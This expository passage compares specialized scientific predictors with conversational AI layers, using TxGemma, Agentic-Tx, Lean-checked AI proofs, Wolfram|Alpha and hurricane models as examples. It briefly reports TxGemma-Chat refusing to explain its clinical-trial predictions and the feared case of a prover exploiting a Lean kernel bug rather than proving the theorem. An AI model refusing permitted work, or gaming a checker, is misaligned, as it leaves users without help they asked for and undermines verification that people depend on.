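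| Passes a phase 1 trial | Ranking | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.622 | 0.557 |
| Strength of binding to a protein | Correlation | 0.737 | 0.448 | 0.676 | 0.211 |
| Fat solubility | Average error (lower is better) | 0.565 | 0.985 | 0.539 | 0.842 |
| Causes cancer | Accuracy | 0.839 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.911 |

Some losses were much larger than the median. Given one toxic drug and one safe one, the larger Predict model would rate the toxic one as riskier 89% of the time, and Chat only 64%. The losses were largest on tasks with numerical answers. Chat's better result on cancer-causing compounds is less impressive than it looks, because the test set has only 56 compounds and the larger models differed on three of them.

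Google trained a second set of models using only data it could license for commercial use, and released only that set. These models serve as a partial replication. At the larger size, Predict beat Chat on 55 of 60 tasks, but some individual results reversed. On predicting the ingredients needed to make a given molecule, Chat won by 0.091 to 0.084 in the first set but lost by 0.090 to 0.281 in the second. Predict's overall advantage is therefore much more reliable than the result for any one task.

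### Whether conversation caused the loss

The comparison can't show whether Chat predicted worse because it learned to converse or because it trained on less drug data. Both versions trained on 67 billion tokens in total, so every general example in Chat's training took the place of a drug example. Predict went through the drug data 12 times. If the 30% share refers to tokens, Chat trained on about 20 billion tokens of drug data, enough to go through it only 3.6 times. Testing a copy of Predict stopped after 20 billion tokens would have separated the two explanations. If that copy had done as badly as Chat, a company could probably avoid most of the loss by paying for a longer training run.

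The comparison also can't show how much having a model of humans hurts performance, because Predict probably has one too. It started from Gemma-2, which had learned from general text. Wang and colleagues attribute Predict's poor conversation to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities during new training, but a model can retain an ability that no longer shows in its answers. For example, researchers got the chess model Maia-2 to find the best moves at its lowest skill settings by retraining only its last layer. Nobody has reported a similar test on TxGemma-Predict, or looked for a model of the user in either version.

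TxGemma-Predict beat the best specialized model on only 26 of the 66 tasks, though it was either better or within 10% on 50. Some of those specialized models are networks that treat a molecule as a graph of atoms and have no language ability. A company that cared only about accuracy on one property might well choose a specialized model over both versions of TxGemma.

### Explanations that come after the answer

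Chat is less accurate than Predict, but it can explain its answers. Wang and colleagues gave the larger Chat model the same molecule for which Predict had answered "(B)", and it also answered that the molecule crosses the barrier. When they asked why, it cited the molecule's fat solubility, moderate weight, acceptable number of hydrogen-bonding groups and lack of electric charge.

A chemist would consider all of these properties, but the explanation wrongly attributes the fat solubility partly to a "long alkyl chain", meaning a string of carbon atoms. The molecule's longest open chain is only three carbons ending in an alcohol group. Chat also gave its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer. MYCIN's explanations were clumsier, but they consisted of rules the program had used.

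Wang and colleagues call Chat's explanations "a crucial window into the model's decision-making", but warn that they reflect correlations, not necessarily causes. They present examples but do not measure whether the explanations match how Chat reaches its predictions. Researchers could test this by altering the feature each explanation cites, across many molecules, and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. If it usually doesn't, the explanations are plausible chemistry but not a reliable account of how Chat makes its predictions.

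Chat's predictions of clinical trial outcomes were harder to explain. When asked for its reasons in the ordinary way, Chat refused and referred the user to other sources. The researchers then rewrote the prompt so that Chat gave five steps of reasoning before its answer, which meant the steps could have influenced it. For an ovarian cancer drug, the reasoning was that patients need new treatments, that the structure might be toxic, and that most drugs go through laboratory testing before a first trial. Chat concluded that the trial would succeed. Much of this argument would apply to almost any cancer drug. Chat's ranking score on this task was 0.557, barely better than guessing, which a user could not have known from the five steps alone.

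AlphaFold's confidence score is more useful here, although it doesn't explain the predicted structure. Biologists can use it to see which parts of the structure to distrust, and researchers can check the score against experiments without considering who will read it.

### A general model that calls the predictors

Wang and colleagues also built Agentic-Tx, which separates conversation from prediction. Gemini handles the conversation and plans the work, using 18 tools. Five return TxGemma's predictions of properties such as toxicity or binding strength, and one queries TxGemma-Chat. The others search the literature and the web, or look up molecules, genes and proteins. After each tool call, Gemini uses the result to choose the next step.

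In one example, the user asks which of two molecules is the better drug candidate. Agentic-Tx looks up both and finds that the second is less soluble in fat, which is often an advantage. It then runs the toxicity predictor on only the second molecule, gets "not toxic", and recommends that molecule. This is poor reasoning, but the log shows every step, so a chemist can spot the missing prediction and run it.

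The next table compares three generations of Gemini Pro alone and as part of Agentic-Tx. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Number of questions | Gemini 1.5, alone / with tools | Gemini 2.0, alone / with tools | Gemini 2.5, alone / with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better drug candidate | 1,001 | 55.6 / 65.0 | 58.4 / 65.5 | 65.5 / 66.2 |
| General chemistry | 236 | 74.9 / 80.6 | 79.6 / 83.4 | 82.8 / 84.5 |
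| Graduate-level chemistry | 47 | 48.2 / 51.8 | 53.3 / 62.4 | 79.5 / 81.7 |
| Expert-level chemistry and biology | 235 | 10.6 / 11.9 | 11.1 / 14.5 | 17.9 / 20.1 |

The tools helped in all 12 comparisons. The newest model gained least at choosing drug candidates, where the improvement shrank from 9.4 percentage points to 0.7. Its 2.2-point gain in graduate-level chemistry amounts to one question. Wang and colleagues did not report results without the TxGemma tools, so it is unclear how much the predictors contributed. On the expert-level questions, the agent mostly searched PubMed and Wikipedia.

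These tests also differ from the 66 prediction tasks, so Agentic-Tx's scores can't be compared directly with Chat's. But Agentic-Tx uses TxGemma-Predict itself to predict toxicity, and talking to Gemini doesn't change Predict's weights. Users can therefore ask questions in plain language without accepting Chat's lower accuracy.

None of this had been tried in a laboratory when the paper appeared. The paper does describe a use that doesn't need conversation. With 64 chips, the largest Predict model could screen about 600,000 molecules a day, which is too many for a chemist to discuss one at a time.

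### Science workbenches in 2026

Makers of scientific products have since favoured this third arrangement. In May 2026, Kohli and Matias wrote in *Gemini for Science* that a new era of discovery would come not from "narrow, specialized models, but general agents". The product they announced still depends on narrow models. It gives agents access to more than 30 scientific databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database. They note that AlphaFold has helped over 3 million researchers.

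*Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the search for new antibiotics. According to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026), the researcher sets the goal and strategy, and the agent searches databases and the literature. The agent can fetch a structure from the AlphaFold Database and highlight part of it in a 3D viewer, where the researcher can mark another part and ask about it. The work has produced one candidate molecule, which is now in laboratory tests. In November, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to searching for and proposing drug compounds.

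Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude Science, on June 30. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) describes a "generalist coordinating agent" with over 60 skills and connections to outside tools. Quartz (2026) reports that the product runs on existing Claude models rather than a specialized one. It can call separate predictors, such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, for protein structures.

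A general model may use such predictors badly. NVIDIA, which supplies some of these connections, says a general agent may recognize that a task calls for protein folding without knowing which model to run, how to format the request or which settings matter. In the company's internal tests, packaged instructions raised the share of tasks done correctly from 60% to 100%. NVIDIA sells the hardware and has an interest in the result, but the errors it describes are plausible. They are also hard for a user to notice if the agent reports only its conclusion.

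Evidence about what drug researchers want is thin, and much of it comes from companies with products to sell. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* reports that, in the company's own interviews with researchers in chemistry, physics, biology and computational fields, 91% wanted more AI in their research and 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier. Even if these figures are accurate, they don't show that researchers want conversational tools. A fluent explanation can increase trust without making a prediction more reliable, while a calibrated confidence score or a laboratory test addresses reliability directly.

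### What separation costs

Of these predictors, only AlphaFold had almost no information about people to begin with. Its users therefore have to learn to prepare a sequence, fill in a form and read a confidence score. Millions of them have done so, probably because the alternative was months in a laboratory. Users might not make the same effort for a predictor that saved them only an afternoon.

TxGemma-Predict is a weaker example because keeping it behind Gemini spares it further training on conversation but does not remove what it inherited from Gemma-2. A maker who wanted full separation could give Gemini a specialist trained only on molecules, which would also predict better on many of the 66 tasks. The remaining drawback is that Gemini, which has learned a great deal about people, selects which predictions the chemist sees. In the example with two drug candidates, the predictor may have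 been perfectly accurate, but the recommendation was still unsound because Gemini ran the predictor on only one candidate.

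## Theorem provers: checked by machine, read by people

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, whereas a chemist who doubts Gemini's choice of drug candidate has to test it in the laboratory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the computer's check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An AI system with little information about people seems ideal for finding formal proofs, but mathematicians also want to pose problems in ordinary language and know why a theorem is true.

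### Three lines of Lean

This Lean proof establishes that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number.

```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  use n
  ring
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n* there is a *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The second line sets *k* to *n*, which leaves *n* + *n* = 2*n* to prove. The third calls `ring`, a program that proves routine algebraic identities. Lean turns the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small component called the *kernel* checks each one. If the second line were `use n + 1`, the remaining equation would be false and Lean would report an error, however persuasive a comment beside the line was.

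A prover rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts gains nothing by learning what convinces mathematicians. Lean independently checks the proof itself.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared a prover might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Exploiting a kernel bug would require a prover to have knowledge of software but not of people.

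### Checking what was proved

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a short Lean version that looks right also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because the prover would succeed.

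Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a statement that listed the wrong groups would be false and so unprovable.

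In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers written by AI. It included Lean code for 290 of the results, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code stated the theorem.

### From formal statements to ordinary prose

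People also have to write formal statements before a prover can start, and this was one of the first jobs AI companies tried to remove. Progress is easiest to follow at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with the reinforcement learning method behind AlphaZero. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and was rewarded when Lean accepted a proof. A version of Gemini had translated the training problems into Lean, but people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry in its own formal language. At the 2025 Olympiad, DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a general model that spends extra time reasoning and that read the problems and answered them in English.

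| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problems | Formal statements that people had translated | The official English text |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42, silver-medal level | 35 of 42, gold-medal level |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the students' limit of 4.5 hours per session |
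| Check | Formal verification, then scoring by two mathematicians | Scoring by the Olympiad's own graders |

The two contests had different problems, so the scores are only a rough guide to how much the systems improved. Deep Think was clearly more convenient because nobody had to translate anything for it. The Olympiad's president also reported that graders found its solutions clear and mostly easy to follow.

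With Deep Think, DeepMind gave up the formal check. The proofs counted as correct because expert readers accepted them. DeepMind had also given the model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems, so it had information about what graders consider a good answer. There is no sign that it fooled anyone, and an Olympiad is about the safest place to rely on human judgement because the graders already know how to solve the problems.

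New research is harder to grade. Mathematicians have had to go through OpenAI's 700 papers without a marking scheme, and Xena reports that three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had hoped that Lean would take over the checking so that referees could concentrate on whether a result was worth publishing.

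### Plain language with Lean underneath

A company can let users ask questions in English and still check the proofs by machine, as the start-up Harmonic did with Aristotle. Lean's timeline lists Aristotle as an October 2025 release. Harmonic had already reported that Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, the same number as Deep Think, with proofs checked by Lean.

Aristotle first drafts an argument in ordinary mathematical language and breaks it into *lemmas*, smaller results that together prove the theorem. It translates these into Lean, and a search program looks for a formal proof of each one. If Lean reports errors or the search gets stuck, the system revises the draft and tries again. The user gets a proof that anyone can check without trusting Aristotle.

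Aristotle's informal draft guides its search, so its use of language goes beyond putting results into words, as a language layer does for a chess engine. If a user asks in English, Aristotle has to write the formal statement, and a user who can't read Lean can't tell whether it proved the theorem they asked about. Users who write their own formal statements avoid this problem. Some mathematicians use Aristotle for small jobs inside larger projects. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) described a group project of 35,600 lines of Lean, nearly all of it written by people. Aristotle had generated part of one late addition, and a person had edited the result.

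Specialized provers now compete with general models that write Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Such a mathematician may see little reason to pay for a separate prover.

Machine-checked proofs complicate Kumar and Garrabrant's case for leaving out human models. A general model has learned a great deal about people, including reviewers, but the Lean kernel will still reject its faulty proofs, so its proofs can be audited independently of what it has learned. The model can still use that information in everything the kernel doesn't check, including the choice of statement and the accompanying prose.

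### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every zero lies on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and a generalized version of it, found with Claude.

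*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes a collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards the right analogue of that setting. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, with no paper. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he admitted this figure was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had doubted that any readable version was possible and had deliberately made the Lean proof long.

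None of this delayed the verdict, which the Lean and Mathlib communities published the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified the proof on four grounds: the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. The first was unusually easy to establish because people had written the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also described that work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could therefore have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

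Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that every file compiled, that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as did Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who describes his in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The kernels determined whether the proof passed, so using Anthropic's agent to test a proof by Anthropic's model is a less serious weakness than it would be if the checks had relied on Claude's opinion. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

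### What mathematicians wanted next

The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand but wrote more bluntly that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". He thought extracting the ideas would take years.

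In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced the same day by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the flow of ideal fluids came first, followed by a related proof whose strategy was clear but whose paper still needed work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last, although Tao noted that mathematicians could at least talk to its human author.

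Tao (2026) had used the equations of fluid flow in September to explain why digestion matters. He argued that settling the main open question about them would hardly change weather forecasting. Much of the problem's value lay in the further progress it could inspire, and a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. A few days later, Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of another AI-assisted proof over the phone, which Tao (2026) called a "refreshing change" from AI-based communication.

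### Who wrote the readable versions

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the original files of the Riemann proof contained any comments. Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof automatically, but software that deleted unused code could remove at most about 8% of it, and the shortened version never compiled. Most of the code built up mathematics that Lean's library lacked, and only 6.6% belonged to the final argument.

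On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and builds in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, with explanatory notes and a navigation guide. Sutherland checked both editions, which prove the same theorems. The readable edition's additional 224,000 lines are there to help people and do not make the result more certain.

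Rubinstein released a guide in ordinary mathematical prose within a day of the announcement, and a 265-page second version a day later. Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical analytic number theory, and limited it to the original Riemann hypothesis. It works through the simplest case of the construction in full. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but it is not yet a proof because it proves none of the thirteen outright. It also lists what remains to be written.

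Other readers produced maps of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) condenses the argument to three steps: number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes, a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict that bound, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* displays every file as a rectangle that the reader can open, and uses a classifier to predict each file's field of mathematics. The classifier and a language model agree only about half the time, so at least one of them is often wrong.

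AI helped to write most of these accounts, but nobody has measured how much of the work it did or how well readers understood the results. In Rubinstein's guide, at least, people chose the audience and the case to start with. Even so, an unaided mathematician could hardly have written 265 pages about an unfamiliar proof in two days.

### A refutation made simpler

The other major result of that autumn needed much less rescuing. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether a set of constraints, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

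OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that refutes it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time is, apart from less important factors,

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The hypothesis fails because log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the ratio is 1 for 65,536 variables and still ½ when the number of variables has 78 digits. A bound like this does not imply a practical speed-up. Researchers value it for the idea behind it and for what it reveals about other problems.

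OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. By October 28, in the week of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They gave up the best possible bound for clarity, which was a good trade because any bound that falls below every 2^(*cn*) is enough. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's version but did not mention whether either author had used AI. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

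### What a written proof leaves out

Fortnow had described the gap between checking a proof and understanding it a week before the refutation. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls being asked as a graduate student in 1985 to read a difficult manuscript. He spent many hours on it and checked every step, but when he began presenting the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had found another way to prove it.

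To certify a proof, a kernel needs every step but no information about who will read it. A proof written for people leaves out what its readers can fill in. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from one of Lance Fortnow's expositions. The argument uses the fact that *n*ᵏ2⁻ⁿ is less than 1 when *n* is large enough, but with *k* = 2 the inequality fails for *n* = 2, 3 and 4. A human reader sees at once that these few small cases don't matter, but a Lean proof has to deal with them. Fortnow had left out another step because it seemed obvious, and it was the hardest part to formalize.

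Explaining why a theorem holds therefore does require a model of the reader, but it need not be in the prover. O'Donnell could supply it for the refutation, as Buckmaster did over the phone. Readers can also work out much of the explanation themselves. Fortnow recalls a colleague's view that a badly written proof teaches more because the reader has to reconstruct it, and he now suggests asking an AI model for help with a difficult step. The reader's question then shows what needs explaining, as a physician's question to MYCIN did.

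Lean does not check any of these explanations. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can be true even if the text people learn from is wrong. A readable proof without a formal check can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also appeared online, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Rubinstein's guide reduces this risk by identifying which claims it takes from the Lean code and which it has not proved, so readers know which parts Lean has checked and which they have to take on trust.

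## Keeping the engine apart from the language layer: Wolfram|Alpha and weather models

Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof without information about who submitted it, and other programs and people do the explaining. Makers of other technical products can copy this design by adding a separate language layer. Wolfram|Alpha, a website that answers factual and mathematical questions typed in ordinary English, was built this way in 2009, long before chatbots were good enough to serve as that layer.

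### From a question to a calculation

Wolfram|Alpha comes from Wolfram Research, the company behind the mathematical software Mathematica. Its founder, the physicist Stephen Wolfram, describes how it works in a retrospective. As Wolfram (2019) explains in *Wolfram|Alpha at 10*, the site doesn't search the web. Its core consists of data that staff and outside experts have checked and organized, together with programs that calculate from the data. The language layer translates each question into the company's programming language, Wolfram Language. "What was the gdp of france in 1975?" becomes

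`Entity["Country", "France"][Dated["GDP", 1975]]`

From then on it doesn't matter who asked, since a schoolchild and a finance minister get the same figure.

Some information about what people want did enter the database. MIT Technology Review describes a team that prepared government data on 7,000 foods, grouping them so that "milk" would return an average and "skim milk" a specific answer. The average is a guess about what someone who types only "milk" wants to know.

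Wolfram|Alpha's reports required more guesses of this kind. No rule determines which graph to show or how many results to list, and before the launch Wolfram made hundreds of these decisions a day. The site was meant to behave as people wanted, even where that wasn't logically perfect. These decisions affect which results the user sees first but not the results themselves.

### Guessing what the asker meant

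Many questions have more than one meaning. "Apple" can be a fruit or a company, and Wolfram counts 29 possible Springfields. Probability theory gives a formula for choosing between them. If *w* is the words and *m* a possible meaning, then

P(*m* | *w*) ∝ P(*w* | *m*) × P(*m*)

The left side is the probability that the asker meant *m*, given the words. P(*w* | *m*) is the chance that someone who meant *m* would have used those words. P(*m*), the *prior*, is the chance that this asker would want to know about *m* in the first place. Both quantities on the right are facts about people, namely how they phrase things and what they want.

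The table applies the formula to two people who type only "apple". All the figures are invented. People who mean the company are less likely to type just "apple" because some would type its stock symbol instead.

| Asker | Meaning | Prior | Chance of typing "apple" | Prior × chance | Probability of this meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry cook | Fruit | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 97% |
| Pastry cook | Company | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 3% |
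| Share trader | Fruit | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 18% |
| Share trader | Company | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 82% |

The cook probably means the fruit, and the trader probably means the company. A language layer that can't distinguish them has to make the same guess for both, so it will get one of them wrong.

A more detailed question can make up for this, which reduces the need for a user model. Suppose the trader types "apple vitamin C", and that one in 100 people asking about the fruit would type this, compared with one in 100,000 people asking about the company. The fruit now scores 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the company 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009, so there is a 99% probability that the trader means the fruit.

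Wolfram|Alpha relies heavily on such clues. Its database includes vitamin content for fruits and net income for companies, so either phrase in a query settles what "apple" means. For Springfield, it has the location, population and fame of each city. According to Wolfram Research's product page, the language layer also uses the asker's location and the earlier conversation, which together form a small user model. The company says it avoids statistical methods, so the software may never calculate these probabilities, but any rule that puts one meaning first has the same effect as a guess about the asker.

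Wolfram|Alpha states its assumption about the query at the top of the report and offers alternatives, so the user can check its guess. In *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work*, Wolfram (2010) reports that when people gave Mathematica instructions in English, one reading was usually obvious in practice, though he had expected that they would often have to choose between several possible programs. Users can also keep the translated code and delete their English sentence, so that later changes to the language layer can't alter the meaning of their program.

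### Early failures

At launch, Wolfram|Alpha could give the area of a football field but not of a soccer pitch. When Scientific American (2009) asked Wolfram|Alpha whether it was any good, the system returned its standard message that it wasn't sure what to do with the input.

*Wolfram|Alpha: The First Year* reports that about two-thirds of queries got a response at launch and over 90% did a year later. Wolfram (2012) announced in April that the site was giving "complete, successful responses" to over 90% of queries, which is a stricter standard than giving any response. The failure rate had been halving about every 18 months. Counting back from 10% at that rate gives about 40% at the launch three years earlier, which is consistent with a third of queries getting no response at all.

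These are the company's own figures, and a response could still be absurd. Wolfram|Alpha once answered the query "guinea pigs" with the number of pigs in the country of Guinea, 86,431. When another user asked what a plum was, it answered with a crater on the moon. It had no entry for the fruit at the time, so the intended meaning had a prior of zero in the formula. It treated the "a" as noise and answered about the only Plum in its database.

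Wolfram's remedy was to add more facts about the world, which he considered at least as important as better grammar. But more facts can also produce stranger interpretations of a query. "Clever population" returned the population of Clever, a small city in Missouri. People who live nearby would expect that answer, but most others wouldn't, so the right interpretation depends on who is asking as well as on the size of the database.

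The other remedy was to study users. Wolfram told Big Think in 2010 that the company launched Wolfram|Alpha when it did because it could learn nothing more from its own tests about how people would phrase questions. Since then, staff have collected each day's queries that the system fails to understand and used them to extend both the language layer and the database. Users probably adapted too, by learning which phrasings worked or by giving up. Either would have raised the success rate without any improvement in the software.

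### A chat model in front

Wolfram|Alpha could answer a short question but couldn't hold a conversation or turn its results into an essay. In *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, Wolfram (2023) proposed connecting it to ChatGPT, which could do both. Both products accepted English, so ChatGPT could send questions to Wolfram|Alpha as a person would.

The connection between ChatGPT and Wolfram|Alpha opened in March 2023. *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (Wolfram, 2023) explains that ChatGPT writes a query, sends it to Wolfram|Alpha, reads the returned text and writes a reply, which may use only part of the result. ChatGPT can also write Wolfram Language code, though the code has to be exactly right. Before the connection, ChatGPT had produced plausible but made-up livestock figures, and afterwards it could report real ones.

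The core had not changed, but it now had two language layers in front of it, and either could make a mistake. When a user asked how big Mercury was, ChatGPT first got an answer about the wrong Mercury and had to send a second query. Given a string of DNA, it didn't call Wolfram|Alpha until the user told it to. To draw a map of beef production, it copied the numbers into its code, so the code did not show their source.

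Users could open a box in the chat to see the query and the raw result, and Wolfram advised them to always do so. This was sound advice, because ChatGPT can give a wrong reply even when the result is correct. Wolfram's *Q&A from April 18, 2023* (2023) warns that ChatGPT still does its own reasoning around the results and that this reasoning can include hallucinations.

OpenAI later discontinued this kind of plugin, but language models can still call Wolfram's software. In February 2026, *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* announced new ways for them to do so, including a standard connection that most chat products support. The language model usually decides when a question needs Wolfram's tools. The company also sells its engine already combined with a language model.

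Wolfram expects language models and its calculation engine to become more closely integrated, eventually through how developers train the models, and the company already offers training data for this purpose. That training would teach language models about Wolfram Language. It wouldn't add anything about people to the engine, so the engine would remain separate.

### Forecasters who read the numbers themselves

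Wolfram|Alpha needed a language layer because most of the public would never learn Wolfram Language. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, already know how to read their models. Google DeepMind's hurricane model produces 50 scenarios for a storm's path, strength and size, up to 15 days ahead. It learned from reconstructions of past weather around the world and from records of nearly 5,000 storms, and nothing in this training rewards it for pleasing a forecaster.

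The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Its staff see DeepMind's predictions as tracks and wind speeds, next to those from physics-based models. In October 2025, forecaster Philippe Papin wrote in a public bulletin that about 40 of DeepMind's 50 scenarios had Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5, the highest. He wasn't ready to forecast that strength because the track was still uncertain, but Melissa did reach it. A count of scenarios conveys the model's confidence without any explanation tailored to the reader.

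The forecasters adopted the model because it was accurate. In DeepMind's published tests, it predicted storm paths better than a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Physicians in the 1980 survey said they would want a computer consultant to explain its advice. Forecasters accepted a model that doesn't explain its predictions, probably because they can check it against every storm within days and compare it with several other models. The model also fits into work they already do, whereas MYCIN required a separate session at a terminal.

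Google has since built a language layer for other users. In October 2025 it described a Gemini-based agent that can combine weather forecasts with population maps and satellite images to tell an analyst which communities a storm threatens. Gemini calls the specialized models as tools, as it does in Agentic-Tx, so they need no retraining. Most of the public still relies on the center's forecasters to turn the models' output into warnings.

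### What gets lost in text

In all of these products, the core and the language model exchange readable queries and results. The exchange is easy to inspect, but the text may omit information that the language model could use. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (September 2026), S I, Singh and colleagues, a team from Adobe and several universities, measured this loss in chess. They connected a version of Leela, the engine that learns from self-play, to Qwen3, an open language model, and compared two designs.

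In the text-only design, Qwen3 can query Leela about any position and receives a short list of good moves, each with a probability and an evaluation. The other design, LLAMIA, adds 32 tokens to this text that a person can't read. A small connecting network makes these tokens by converting 1,024 numbers from Leela's second-to-last layer into the form Qwen3 uses internally to represent words.

The researchers first trained only the connecting network, on 5 million positions, until Qwen3 could name Leela's preferred moves from that network's output. They then trained Qwen3 and the connecting network together with reinforcement learning. The text-only version had the same language model, tasks and rewards. Leela stayed frozen in both designs.

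The six tasks all require information about people as well as chess. In two, the system predicts human moves, one for ordinary players rated 1100 to 1900 and one for unusual conditions, such as grandmaster games or a player short of time. In another two, it ranks puzzles by how hard people find them and by how interesting Lichess website users rate them. In the last two, it explains why a player made a move and comments on a whole game. The table gives scores for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3, which have 4 and 14 billion parameters. Higher scores are better, but scores in different rows aren't comparable.

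| Task | Measure | 4 billion, text only | 4 billion, LLAMIA | 14 billion, text only | 14 billion, LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players' moves | % predicted | 41 | 50 | 45 | 53 |
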